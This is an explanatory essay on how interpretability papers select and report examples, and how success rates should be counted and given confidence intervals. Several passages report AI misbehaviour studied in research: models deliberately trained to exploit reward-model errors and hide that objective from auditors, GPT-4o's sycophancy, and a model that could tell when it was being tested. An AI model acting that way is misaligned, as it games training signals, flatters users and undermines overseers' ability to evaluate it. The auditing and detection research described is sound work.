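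Even models that usually chose the wrong article had some planning features. A study that counted these features would therefore report a higher rate of planning than one that required the model to use them successfully.

To study longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen gave each model the first lines of 985 couplets and had it write the second lines. The larger models rhymed more than half the time, but some of these rhymes may not have been planned, because a model can also choose a rhyming word when it reaches the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models often identify a rhyme in advance but seldom plan far ahead, even at the largest size. In the couplets, they did not find the models working backwards from the rhyme to choose the rest of the line.

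*Where's the Plan?* (2026) trains probes (small classifiers) to read the coming rhyme word from a model's internal activity, using 1,000 couplets for training and another 200 for testing. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest model had probes that did clearly better at the line break than at later positions. This fits the idea that planning increases with size, but a probe can also read information that the model doesn't use. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of the model's future tokens, even though the model doesn't need to plan them.

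### A rhyme experiment with every pair counted

In the planning experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rhyme changed only when the researchers intervened at the line break. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tries a similar intervention on four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. One analysis covers 444 pairs of a prompt and a replacement rhyme, and records the intervention's effect at every position in the prompt.

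In 247 of the 444 pairs, the strongest effect was more than ten times the background level. In each of these, it occurred at the last token of the prompt, just before the model had to produce the rhyme word. The intervention had no meaningful effect at the line break in any pair. This suggests that the intervention pushed the model towards a word at the last moment and did not change a plan.

The intervention had a detectable effect in 56% of pairs, and all 247 detectable effects were at the last token. The replacement word reached a probability of at least 10% in 6% of pairs (28). The result could be reported as 100%, 56% or 6%, and a reader who saw only "247 out of 247" might think that the intervention usually changes the rhyme.

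Jacopin also tested the line break without using features, by replacing all of the model's internal activity there with activity from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. He reports that Lindsey and colleagues got Claude 3.5 Haiku to end its line with an injected word in 70% of cases in a random sample of 25 poems.

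These results are compatible. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a much larger model, and other studies also find fewer signs of planning in small models. In his main experiments, Jacopin also chose features by the words they directly promote, which favours features that act just before the model produces a word. He describes his work as a stress test rather than a faithful reproduction. It shows that the effect does not extend to these small models under these methods, but it does not measure how often Claude plans.

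### Five prompts in GPT-2 small

In a LessWrong post, David describes a project that tried to explain how GPT-2 small chooses its next token, using an earlier method that traces connections between sparse autoencoder features. Under his strict standard, each step back through the graph of connections had to add to the explanation, starting with the feature that most influenced the output.

The project reports results for five prompts. The top feature matched the model's prediction in two of them and did not match in the other three. The matches were "Copyright (C", where the top feature promoted closing parentheses, and "To be or not to be, that is the", where it promoted "question". For "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", the top feature promoted various surnames that go with Michael, which is close but doesn't explain why the model chose "Jordan". For "Good morning starshine, the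 Earth says", the model's top choice was "hello", but the feature seemed to be about computer code.

In the two cases that matched, the researchers looked at what had activated the top feature. Both times, two of the three strongest influences had no clear meaning, and the third was a feature for casual exclamations. By David's standard, none of the five prompts had a full explanation. He adds that one can often "cherry-pick a sensible, informative node activation" from such a graph, so a paper could have presented the same graphs as a success.

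David concludes that features from separate layers can't be linked into full explanations, and that cross-layer transcoders are probably needed. Five prompts are too few to support this. A method that worked on a quarter of all prompts would still fail on all five randomly chosen prompts about 24% of the time (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24). Cross-layer transcoders might well be better, but finding out would require testing both methods on the same, larger set of prompts.

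### Testing automated descriptions of graphs

Automated methods make it practical to test many graphs. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) grouped the features in graphs from Gemma-2-2B and tested the groups with swaps like the one that made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento". They counted a swap as successful if the model's continuation included the first part of the target answer.

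| Type of question | Pairs tested | Swaps that succeeded | With random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The success rate across all 2,762 pairs is about 70%, but the average of the rates for the four types of question is only 53%. The pooled rate is higher because most of the pairs are about state capitals, so it is a poor guide to the other three types. The researchers developed their method on state capitals, which makes the other types a better test of how well it generalises.

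The 2,450 pairs also reuse the same 50 graphs, so their results are not independent. Some states, including Nevada, Maine and Alaska, almost never worked as targets, and one weak target can cause dozens of failures.

Birardi and Paulo counted a pair as a success if any of seven combinations of features worked, and searched for a better intervention strength when the default failed. Both choices make the rates higher than someone using one fixed setting should expect. The random features also got several attempts and a search over strengths, so the large gap between the two columns is still good evidence that the groups contain the right features.

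Feature groups made by hand did about as well as the automatic ones. With Dallas as the target, the automatic groups changed the answer to Austin for 40 of the 49 other states, the handmade groups did so for 38, and random features did so for none. Handmade groups were available only for the Dallas graph, so the test of those groups still used the automatic method to find the original state's features.

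*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scored human and automated descriptions of eight groups of neurons involved in the state-capitals task by how well each description predicted the group's behaviour. The automated descriptions were better at predicting the group's effect on the output for seven groups and tied on the eighth. In predicting which parts of the input activated the group, the automated descriptions were better for four groups and the human descriptions for the other four.

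However, the pipeline generates several descriptions for each group and keeps the one with the highest score, which may explain part of its advantage on outputs. The results also cover only eight groups from one well-studied task, so they can't show how often the method would describe an unfamiliar graph correctly.

### Reporting the search as well as the results

Some studies cannot start from a fixed list of cases. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) applied circuit tracing to FLUX.1, a text-to-image model, and describe their search as exploratory. They report inspecting about 2,000 features and building about 150 graphs, so readers can see how much work lies behind the case studies.

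Mazur and colleagues also state that, to be kept, a graph had to suggest a hypothesis they could test, whether or not the test later succeeded. This rule prevents them from dropping a graph because its intervention failed, though the graphs they kept are still probably clearer than average. For ten of the intervention experiments, annotators compared images without knowing which came from the altered model. Readers therefore have much better grounds for judging these examples than they would in a paper that prints only its successes.

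### When success means finding a planted objective

Researchers can also test interpretability on a model whose hidden objective is known to someone else. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score AI answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without being told this objective. Three found it, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not.

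The standard for success is unusually clear here because the organisers knew the right answer. But three out of four is the success rate of teams that all studied the same model, so we can't infer from it how often an audit would find a different objective. It also doesn't measure the success of interpretability alone, since the teams could combine sparse autoencoders with searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour.

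### Which results can be compared?

Each study counts something different as a success:

| Study | Cases | What counts as a success | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, EvalPlus only | 270 coding failures | Annotators see the cause in a heat map or graph | 36 (13%), by inference |
| Jacopin | 444 pairs of prompt and rhyme | The replacement word reaches a probability of 10% | 28 (6%) |
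| David | 5 prompts | Every step back through the graph adds to the explanation | 0 |
| Birardi and Paulo, state capitals | 2,450 pairs of states | At least one variant swaps the answer | 72.8% |
| Marks and colleagues | 4 teams, one model | The team identifies the hidden objective | 3 |

Like the scores for features, these percentages should not be ranked against each other, because they measure different things. A swap can succeed even if no one understands the rest of the graph, and an annotator can accept an explanation that would fail an intervention test.

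Comparisons within a study are much safer. Birardi and Paulo used the same 49 states for the human and automatic groups, and Tan and colleagues masked tokens in the same 60 failures with each attribution method. In both studies, a difference between methods can't come from one having easier cases. The 40 and 38 successful swaps are too close to show that either way of grouping features is better, but both are far above the result for random features.

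Tan and colleagues' figure of 13% to 16% of all benchmark failures is lower than the "about a quarter" of prompts for circuit tracing, but this doesn't show that their method explains less. They studied only mistakes, used a different method and lost most of their cases before the analysis began.

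## Does selective presentation inflate the field's sense of what it understands?

Critics of interpretability research argue that selective presentation leads the field to believe it understands neural networks better than it does. On their account, researchers publish the cases in which their method worked, and readers who see no success rate, or overlook the one given, conclude that the method usually works. Many authors openly say that they select their cases, but it is much harder to tell whether readers then draw the wrong conclusion.

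### Judging methods by their best cases

In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 works on the internals of neural networks and called cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive". They accept that a striking example can illustrate an idea or provide a specific insight, but they object to judging a method by its best performance. Many papers encourage this by showcasing a single very successful application, often in a toy model.

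Selective presentation can lead researchers to overestimate a method and can steer the field towards methods that explain only simple things. For example, a method that matches concepts to single neurons will produce clear examples when a concept has its own neuron, but it can't help when the model spreads a concept over many. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this method explains 5 concepts in 100 perfectly and fails on the rest, while a more general method gives a rough but useful account of 60. If the paper on each method shows only its five best cases, the narrower method looks better, and other researchers may adopt it.

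Räuker and colleagues call selective presentation "pervasive", which is a claim about frequency. Their evidence is a dozen works in which a method did well on only a fraction of examples, not a count of how many papers select their cases. Their judgement deserves weight because they read so much of the literature, but it doesn't establish how common the practice is.

The critics' best example is feature visualisation, which generates an image that excites a chosen neuron in an image classifier as strongly as possible. Some of the results suggested that neurons respond to recognisable things such as whiskers. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) write in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that visualisations that were not cherry-picked are often abstract and strange-looking, so it is hard to tell what concept they correspond to. Hendrycks and Hiscott do not say what proportion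 are like this.

Räuker and colleagues cite a study in which real images that strongly activate a neuron could be more useful to people than generated ones for predicting how the neuron would respond to other images, even though the generated images had seemed to offer special insight into the network. Generated images are still useful because they aren't limited to what a dataset contains, and researchers can use both.

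Hendrycks and Hiscott see a pattern of excitement followed by disappointment in interpretability research. One of their examples is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most to a decision. In 2020, researchers found that setting layers of the network to random values barely changed the maps. Another example is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. It took months to find a group of components involved in one task, and those components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent".

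However, a list of disappointments is as selective as a list of successes. Neither includes all the attempts, so neither shows how often interpretability research leads to useful results. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists several successes. In 2013, researchers used a new method for explaining image classifiers to build a better one. Later, the discovery of induction heads led to improvements in a different type of language model, and work on internal "register tokens" improved image models. Potts says he could make the list very long.

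Potts recommends assessing interpretability claim by claim instead of dismissing the whole area, but he largely agrees with the critics on safety and writes that he still has no safety success story. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody found a circuit that caused it.

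### How much of a model does an example explain?

An explanation can be correct and still cover little of what a component does. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) debated how much this matters. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris were sceptical. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was more optimistic but agreed that the field's methods were not yet useful for practical tasks outside interpretability.

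Greenblatt's opening complaint was that current work fails to explain much of models' performance. To measure this, researchers can replace a component with a simple program that does only what the explanation describes, then see how well the model predicts text. Loss measures how bad the predictions are, so lower is better. The share of the component's contribution that the explanation recovers is

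(L_removed − L_explained) / (L_removed − L_original),

where L_removed is the loss when the component's output is replaced by its average, L_explained is the loss with the simple program, and L_original is the loss of the intact model. If these were 3.50, 3.42 and 3.00 (invented numbers), the explanation would recover 0.08 / 0.50 = 16%.

Induction heads, which copy from earlier text, are among the field's best-known discoveries. One participant in the debate guessed that a program doing strict induction would recover 10% to 20% of what the heads contribute, and another said this matched his team's experiments. If so, a paper could show many texts on which such a head performs strict induction, and readers could easily miss that most of its contribution comes from something else.

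Nanda replied that induction heads are still important because a mechanism that recurs across many models is evidence that the inside of a language model isn't an incomprehensible mess, as it could have been. He made the same argument about a neuron that responds to French text, though he acknowledged that his team had studied it only on parliamentary proceedings and that there are several such neurons. The sceptics didn't dispute that models contain structure, but they worried that "French neuron" may describe when a neuron is active and not what it does.

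Nanda also gave an example of a better-tested explanation. Researchers he supervised concluded that one attention head in GPT-2 Small performs copy suppression, meaning it lowers the probability of repeating a word from earlier in the text. Copy suppression explained 77% of the head's effect across ordinary text, or 30% to 40% under a more specific version of the explanation. Nanda recalled that the researchers also used software to filter out the clear cases, randomly sampled the remaining texts on which the head helped most, and found mostly variants of the same behaviour. These tests are much better evidence about the head's general role than chosen examples would be.

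Greenblatt thought that even 77% was far too low for large models and suggested a threshold of about 99%. His argument depends on how little separates strong models from weaker ones when we measure average loss. Suppose that a crude baseline, which guesses words from their frequency, has a loss of 7.0, a weaker model has a loss of 2.1 and a stronger one has a loss of 2.0 (again, invented numbers). The weaker model then achieves

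(7.0 − 2.1) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 98%

of the stronger model's improvement over the baseline. An explanation that recovers 98% of the stronger model's performance might cover only what the weaker model could already do, and leave out whatever makes the stronger one dangerous. By Greenblatt's rough estimate, losing 2% would take GPT-4 down to the level of GPT-3.5.

The reply was that the differences that matter for safety may be concentrated in a few crucial places, so researchers could test their explanations there instead of on all text. The test itself may also cause some of the missing performance, because replacing any component disturbs the rest of the model. The sceptics saw no reason to assume that this accounts for much of the gap, and the participants did not reach agreement.

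The share of performance an explanation must account for depends on what a researcher claims, so no single threshold can settle the question. Claiming that a head sometimes does induction requires no particular share. Claiming to understand the head requires a high share, and claiming that a model contains nothing dangerous may require more than 99%. The optimists partly conceded this last point, since they expected that anyone hoping to prove a model safe by listing all its features would need something like 99.9%.

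### The case for striking examples

Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku "existence proofs". They evaluated circuit tracing systematically in a companion paper, but they consider qualitative investigations "ultimately the best judge of a method's value", just as the usefulness of a microscope depends on what scientists discover with it.

Olah and Jermyn give the fullest defence of this approach in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. They argue that interpretability is too young to rely mainly on numbers, because researchers still disagree about basic ideas such as whether it makes sense to divide a model into features. Researchers in a mature science can design an experiment to decide between two theories, but in a young science they may not have thought of the right theory yet. A nineteenth-century physicist who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy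 would have missed nuclear physics, and no measurement comparing the listed options would have revealed the omission.

Olah and Jermyn also warn against measuring the wrong quantity rigorously. A paper can define a score, report it with error bars, and look scientific even though nobody has shown that the score tracks the property of interest. They give an example from their own team's work on dictionary learning, in which summary statistics made a new training technique look promising. The team discovered the mistake only when they looked at the features themselves. Researchers can therefore overrate a method because of its average score as well as its best examples.

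They suggest that researchers look instead for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern so complex and detailed that neither chance nor the measuring instrument could have produced it. Their main example is Robert Hooke's discovery of cells under a microscope in the seventeenth century. Hooke's drawings would show something real even if he had examined hundreds of other things, found nothing interesting in them, and never reported it.

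This argument is sound for patterns that are complex enough, and we can see why by including the number of attempts. If a pattern has a probability p of appearing by chance in any one place, the probability of finding it at least once in N places is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose a researcher examines 1,000 groups of neurons. A pattern that arises by chance in one group in a hundred will almost certainly turn up. A pattern that arises by chance in one group in a billion has only about a one-in-a-million chance of turning up, so the number of groups examined hardly matters. Hooke's cells are the second kind of pattern. Three neurons that seem to fit together into a plausible story might be the first kind, so the reader needs to know how many groups the researcher examined. In practice, nobody can calculate how likely a pictured pattern is to arise by chance, so people have to judge whether it is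 striking enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

The structure must also come from the model. Olah and Jermyn note that some saliency maps look highly structured mainly because they reproduce the structure of the original image. Lucius Bushnaq raised a similar concern about sparse autoencoders in the comments on Greenblatt and colleagues. He imagined a model that draws animals. Its early layers turn a request into fifty numbers for traits such as furriness and tail length, and its later layers use those numbers to draw the animal. A sparse autoencoder trained on the later layers might find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", even though those layers work only with the fifty numbers. The features would look clear and meaningful because the requests cluster by kind of animal.

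Another commenter, nostalgebraist, thought that this was less likely in language models, which can perform a huge number of tasks but do only about one for any given input. Sam Marks described a test of the concern in which he and his collaborators trained sparse autoencoders on a small language model, then did the same after replacing the model's weights with random values. If the features reflected only patterns in the text, they should look equally good in both cases. The features from the trained model looked much better. Most of the features from the random model had no obvious meaning, and the best ones responded to a single token such as "man".

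Adam Jermyn added that his team had found the same in their one-layer model. However, Greenblatt pointed out that the automated scores in that study were similar with and without random weights, possibly because single-token features are easy to score well on. People looking at the features saw a difference that the scores largely didn't reflect, as Olah and Jermyn would predict. But they also write that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research, and people could easily do so in an informal comparison where they know which features came from which model.

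### Where the defence stops

An existence proof in interpretability shows that a finding holds in the case studied, but not that it generalizes. Similarly, Hooke's drawings of cork established that cork has cells, but it took observations of many other plants and animals to establish that living things in general are made of them.

Lindsey and colleagues go beyond this limit in places. Their discussion describes two examples of Claude 3.5 Haiku working backwards from a goal. It writes a line of poetry to fit a rhyme it has already chosen, and it makes up an intermediate calculation to reach a target answer it was given. They conclude that "models" think ahead about their future goals and use those goals to choose what to do. Two examples in one model can't support a claim about models in general, and later studies of smaller models found much less planning.

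Some of their other general statements have a better basis. They say that several mechanisms operating in parallel are "the rule, not the exception" because they saw this in almost every prompt they investigated, although they chose the prompts themselves. They also report, from a measured comparison, that representations shared across languages are more common in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. Readers therefore have to check each general statement in the paper separately to know how far to trust it.

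The claim that a tool can audit models is also a claim about prevalence, because an auditor needs to know how often the tool would find a problem. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model deliberately trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score AI answers during training. One bias favoured adding a rhyme about the task after a poem. When the team suppressed features related to these biases, the probability that the model would start such a rhyme fell from about 48% to 12%.

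Suppressing the bias features changed all three behaviours the team tested, but the features' role varied. When the model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup, most of the influence came through pathways that did not involve these features, although suppressing them still changed the answer to "vegetables". These results show that attribution graphs can reveal part of a hidden goal, but not how often an auditor would find one without knowing what to look for.

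Lindsey and colleagues warn that a safety audit using their present methods could well miss the important computation. This also limits the comparison with a microscope. An instrument that shows something interesting on a quarter of slides can be excellent for discovery, but a doctor could not use it to rule out parasites in a patient's blood.

### Do readers draw the wrong conclusion?

If selective examples mislead researchers, later papers might cite results without their caveats. Three papers that discuss circuit tracing introduce it without mentioning that it gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts. In its account of earlier work, *ADAG*, by Arora and colleagues, lists the study by Lindsey and colleagues among many others that use similar methods. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes how the replacement model works. *WASD*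 (2026) says that the method aims to reveal the pathways responsible for a model's outputs, and that a single unit of the replacement model often represents a single feature.

Three papers are far too few to show how often citing papers omit the figure. The omission is also weak evidence of a mistaken belief, because related-work sections rarely report how well each method performs, and the authors might know the figure. But someone who learned about circuit tracing only from these introductions would have no reason to expect it to fail on most prompts.

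Other papers are more careful and do not seem to overstate what a few striking examples show. *Unboxing the Black Box* says that most current research addresses only fragments of the goal of reverse-engineering a network and falls short of a holistic understanding. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their annotation method on only one model, 15 reference graphs from earlier work and a relatively simple set of questions about capitals.

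There is better evidence that explanations can make people overconfident, although it comes from other kinds of explanation and other audiences. The closest parallel to selective presentation is *How do I fool you?* (2019), which asked 41 experts in the relevant field whether they would trust a model. People who saw the model itself found it untrustworthy, but two of the three explanations led people to trust it. Their trust seemed to depend mainly on whether the explanation mentioned race and gender. This happened even though the researchers had warned participants that the explanations showed only correlations, so disclaimers may do less than authors hope.

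*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested what people infer about things an explanation leaves out. Participants' confidence was well calibrated for information the explanation stated, but they were overconfident when they misinterpreted what it did not specify. Understanding the stated parts well did not stop them from over-generalising. Critics worry about a similar inference in interpretability, where a case study describes how a model handled one prompt and readers have to guess what happens on others.

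*Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) found that people tended to have more confidence in a model's wrong answers when these came with more explanation, while their confidence in its correct answers did not depend on the amount of explanation. Technical training may not protect people from such effects. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) cites a survey in which a large proportion of data scientists tended to over-trust the output of explanation tools, especially widely used ones.

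These studies make it plausible that selective presentation inflates the field's sense of what it understands. But their participants judged individual models or explanations, whereas readers of interpretability papers judge a research method and may look for its weaknesses. Interpretability researchers also know from their own work how often experiments fail.

No experiment appears to have measured directly whether selected examples make readers of interpretability papers overestimate a method. Designing one would not be difficult. Researchers could randomly assign readers to see the same case studies with or without the method's success rate, then ask them to predict how many of 20 new prompts the method would explain. Comparing the two groups would show whether the rate changes readers' expectations. Researchers would also have to run the method on the 20 prompts and judge the results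 by a fixed standard to find out whether either group was too optimistic.

### Researchers who changed their minds

Public statements by leading researchers give some indication of what the field believes, and in 2025 they were mixed. In March, according to Hendrycks and Hiscott, Google DeepMind announced that it was giving less priority to mechanistic interpretability and described its results with sparse autoencoders as disappointing. In April, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "multiple recent breakthroughs" had convinced him that the field was on the right track and had a real chance of success. He drew a general conclusion from successes, as the critics say people do, but breakthroughs are legitimate evidence of progress, and his statement doesn't show whether he gave them too much weight.

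Nanda had hoped that researchers would fully reverse-engineer AI models, but he now sees interpretability as one useful tool among many. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, summarises the change as a move from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal". Nanda hasn't simply lost confidence in the field, because he has lowered his estimate of what it might achieve but thinks it more likely to achieve something.

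Nanda was blunter in a December 2025 talk about his team's new direction, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He discussed how Anthropic had dealt with a model that could tell when it was being tested. Attempts at near-complete understanding had been no use, he said, but a very simple method had worked. It compares the model's internal activity on prompts that describe a test with its activity on prompts that describe a real conversation, then subtracts the difference.

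Nanda's team had also spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and he said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of that year. The team had been trying to improve what he called "pretty mediocre metrics", such as how well an autoencoder reconstructs a model's activity in an interpretable way. They made more progress once they asked what they could do with the technique. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations researchers had not thought of, but simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

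By Nanda's account, a leading team spent months on a method without knowing whether it was useful. He blames this on the team's reliance on numbers that did not measure usefulness, rather than on striking examples. This problem is closer to the danger that Olah and Jermyn describe. Selected examples may have helped make sparse autoencoders popular in the first place, but nobody seems to have recorded what researchers expected before and after seeing them. Without that record, we can't separate the examples' influence from the usual optimism about a new method.

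## How should a paper report how often its method works?

A team that wants to report a success rate has to plan how it will count attempts before it opens the first dashboard or traces the first prompt, because failed attempts are hard to list afterwards.

### A procedure for counting

The same steps work for features and for prompts:

1. Name the population, meaning the full set of cases that the rate should describe. "Features that fire at least once in 10 million tokens of web text" is a population, and so is "questions that users asked a chatbot in March". "Prompts we found interesting" isn't, because nobody else could draw a new sample from it.
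2. Draw the cases at random. Publish the list and the random seed, the number that lets others repeat the draw.
3. Write down the standard for success before judging any case. For a graph, the standard could be that a judge can name the intermediate steps, and that an intervention fixed in advance changes the model's answer as those steps predict.
4. Set a time limit for each case. Without one, a team will tend to keep working on graphs that look promising and give up early on the rest.
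5. Record every exclusion with its reason, and keep the excluded cases in at least one reported denominator.
6. Have at least two people judge each case independently, and report how often they agreed before discussing it.
7. Count partial successes separately.
8. Publish failures beside successes, and label every printed example as random or chosen.

Tan and colleagues' study of 926 wrong answers reports exclusions well, because readers can see how many cases dropped out before the analysis. A team can also calculate how much the missing cases could change its success rate. Suppose it draws 40 prompts, cannot build a graph for 8 of them, and explains 10 of the other 32. It has explained 31% of the graphs it built. If it had built the other 8, its success rate for all 40 prompts would have been between 25%, if it explained none of them, and 45%, if it explained them all.

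Agreement between judges needs a correction for chance. If two judges each accept 25% of graphs, they would agree on 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of cases even if they accepted graphs at random. A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Judges who agreed on 85% of these graphs would have a kappa of (0.85 − 0.625) / 0.375 = 0.6.

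Partial successes matter because many graphs explain only some of a behaviour. The "Aunt Sally" graph shows which word the model copied but not why attention picked it out. If 10 of 40 graphs fully meet the standard and another 6 meet part of it, the team can report that 25% succeeded fully and 40% succeeded at least partly, and readers can use whichever figure suits their purpose.

Labeling an example as "chosen" is most useful when the label also includes the reason for the choice and the number of candidates. With a label such as "the clearest of 30 confirmed cases", readers can take the selection into account.

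In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recommend, as a statistical control, applying the same method to a copy of the network with random weights and comparing the findings. They also note that psychology and the social sciences adopted preregistration after their replication crisis. An interpretability team could likewise preregister its population, sample, standard and time limit.

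### How precise is the rate?

A random sample gives an estimate of the rate in the population, and the Wilson interval is a standard way to show how uncertain that estimate is. If a share p of n cases succeed, the two ends of the interval are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If many teams each drew their own sample and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

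For 10 successes in 40 prompts, p is 0.25 and z²/n is about 0.096. The formula gives

(0.298 ± 0.1425) / 1.096,

or about 14% to 40%. Ten times as many prompts with the same success rate would make the interval about a third as wide:

| Successes | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 25% | 11% to 47% |
| 10 of 40 | 25% | 14% to 40% |
| 50 of 200 | 25% | 20% to 31% |
| 100 of 400 | 25% | 21% to 29% |

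Other methods give slightly different results. For 5 successes in 20, the more cautious "exact" interval runs from 9% to 49%. A simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), fails when there are no successes, because it gives an interval from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval for no successes in 5 prompts is 0% to 43%. So even if the five prompts in David's GPT-2 small project had been a random sample, the results would have been compatible with a method that works 40% of the time.

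The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Birardi and Paulo's 2,450 pairs of states reuse 50 graphs, so an interval calculated with n = 2,450 would be much too narrow.

An interval accounts for chance variation in a random sample, but not for bias in how the team chose the sample. Suppose a method works on 10% of the questions people ask a chatbot, but a team tries only questions that seem suitable and succeeds on 100 of 400. Its interval of 21% to 29% excludes the true rate. If the team collected more questions in the same way and succeeded on 1,000 of 4,000, the interval would narrow to 24% to 26%, making the estimate look more precise without bringing it any closer to 10%.

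### Weighting features by how often they fire

Interpretable features can make up most of a dictionary but few of its firings, so a paper may also need a weighted rate. If feature i fires with frequency fᵢ, and sᵢ is 1 when it has a usable explanation and 0 when it doesn't, the weighted rate is

Σ fᵢsᵢ / Σ fᵢ.

Applying these weights to an ordinary random sample can give unstable results. In the earlier invented dictionary, 100 of the 1,000 features are uninterpretable but fire 100 times as often as the rest, so the true weighted rate is only about 8%. A random sample of 50 features will contain about 5 uninterpretable ones, but it could easily contain 2 or 8, which would give estimates of 19% or 5%. Because nearly all the weight falls on those few features, a typical sample of 50 is only about as informative as 6 equally weighted cases, by a standard formula for effective sample size, (Σfᵢ)²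 / Σfᵢ².

It is better to draw the sample so that features are already weighted by how often they fire. The team can run the model on a large set of random texts, list every instance of a feature firing, and pick instances at random from that list. A feature that fires 100 times as often is then 100 times as likely to be picked, so the share of successes in the sample estimates the weighted rate, and the Wilson formula applies directly. If the same feature is picked twice, the team judges it once and counts the result twice. A paper can report this rate, which describes the model's activity, alongside the unweighted rate, which describes the dictionary.

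### What papers already publish

Ameisen and colleagues already follow parts of this procedure. For each of their models, they show 50 randomly sampled features from various layers, in addition to thousands of dashboards for the features in their case studies. They don't rate each random feature, so a reader who wants a success rate has to judge them. A reader who found 35 of the 50 clear could estimate a rate of 70%, with an interval of 56% to 81%. That estimate would cover only the layers shown, and it would rely on a single reader who knows what the authors hope to find, which is not ideal.

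Ameisen and colleagues also publish interactive versions of their graphs, so readers can open a supernode and look at the features inside it. Readers need this access because the researchers did not measure how coherent their groupings are and left readers to verify them. They also link to graphs that score especially high or low on their automatic measures, and they publish the graphs for several failures. This makes the examples much easier to check. But they chose the failures to illustrate particular limitations, so readers can't use them to estimate how common failures are.

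The paper uses a randomly sampled set of prompts to compare the replacement model with the original. If two people had also judged the graphs for 40 of these prompts, the paper could have reported a success rate for ordinary text.

In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, a blog post from May 2025, Nanda warns that cherry-picking is particularly dangerous with qualitative evidence such as case studies. He says authors should state how cherry-picked their examples are and ideally add randomly selected ones for context. He makes an exception for existence proofs, where one trustworthy example is enough.

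He also advises authors to track which results they obtained before formulating a claim and which they obtained after, since a prediction that comes true is more impressive than an interpretation of results already seen. Even a successful prediction can mislead, though. In his own study of how small networks learn a type of mathematical operation, he worked out the algorithm he expected before seeing the key evidence, and the evidence seemed to confirm it. Later research found that the networks were doing something different.

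However, Nanda also tells authors to build a paper around one to three claims, put the most compelling experiments in the main text and consider moving others to an appendix. Readers do need a paper to be selective, and he warns against ignoring results that contradict the story. But anyone who reads only the main text will see the best evidence rather than a representative sample. A single sentence there giving the full count would correct for this.

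### Can outsiders detect selection?

Results from Hinns and colleagues suggest that if authors don't disclose how they chose their examples, a reviewer usually won't be able to work it out from the examples themselves. The team tested this on counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have got the loan if you had earned more".

They define an explanation as cherry-picked if the provider's models and methods could have produced another that ranks higher under the provider's criterion. The definition does not include intent, but they assume that the provider chose the models, methods and criterion without looking at the results.

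A provider can look at the possible explanations first and then choose a criterion for selecting one, which Hinns and colleagues call "omittance". In one of their examples, a rejected loan applicant has five possible explanations, and the one that changes the fewest of her details involves her gender. A bank that wants to hide this can say that it ranks explanations by their distance from her actual details, after rescaling each detail to run from 0 to 1. An explanation that leaves gender unchanged then ranks first, with a distance of 1.025 versus 1.044. Because distance is a respectable criterion, the choice doesn't look suspicious.

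What an auditor can find out depends on what the provider discloses. An auditor with full access has the code, the random seeds and the stated criterion. Hinns and colleagues tried this with a model trained on Adult, a standard dataset of census records, and DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals at random. They ran DiCE with ten seeds to get ten explanations for each person, and secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status.

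When the provider claimed to minimise distance, the auditor could see that some reported explanations were not the best available. When the provider claimed to minimise the number of changes, the auditor found no such problem among the first ten people, because their chosen explanations tied with the best ones. Among the first 100 people, 8 had a chosen explanation that was detectably worse.

An auditor who checks only a few cases can easily miss selection at this rate. If 8% of cases show evidence of selection, a random sample of ten will include none of them about 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰). The auditor would need to check 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

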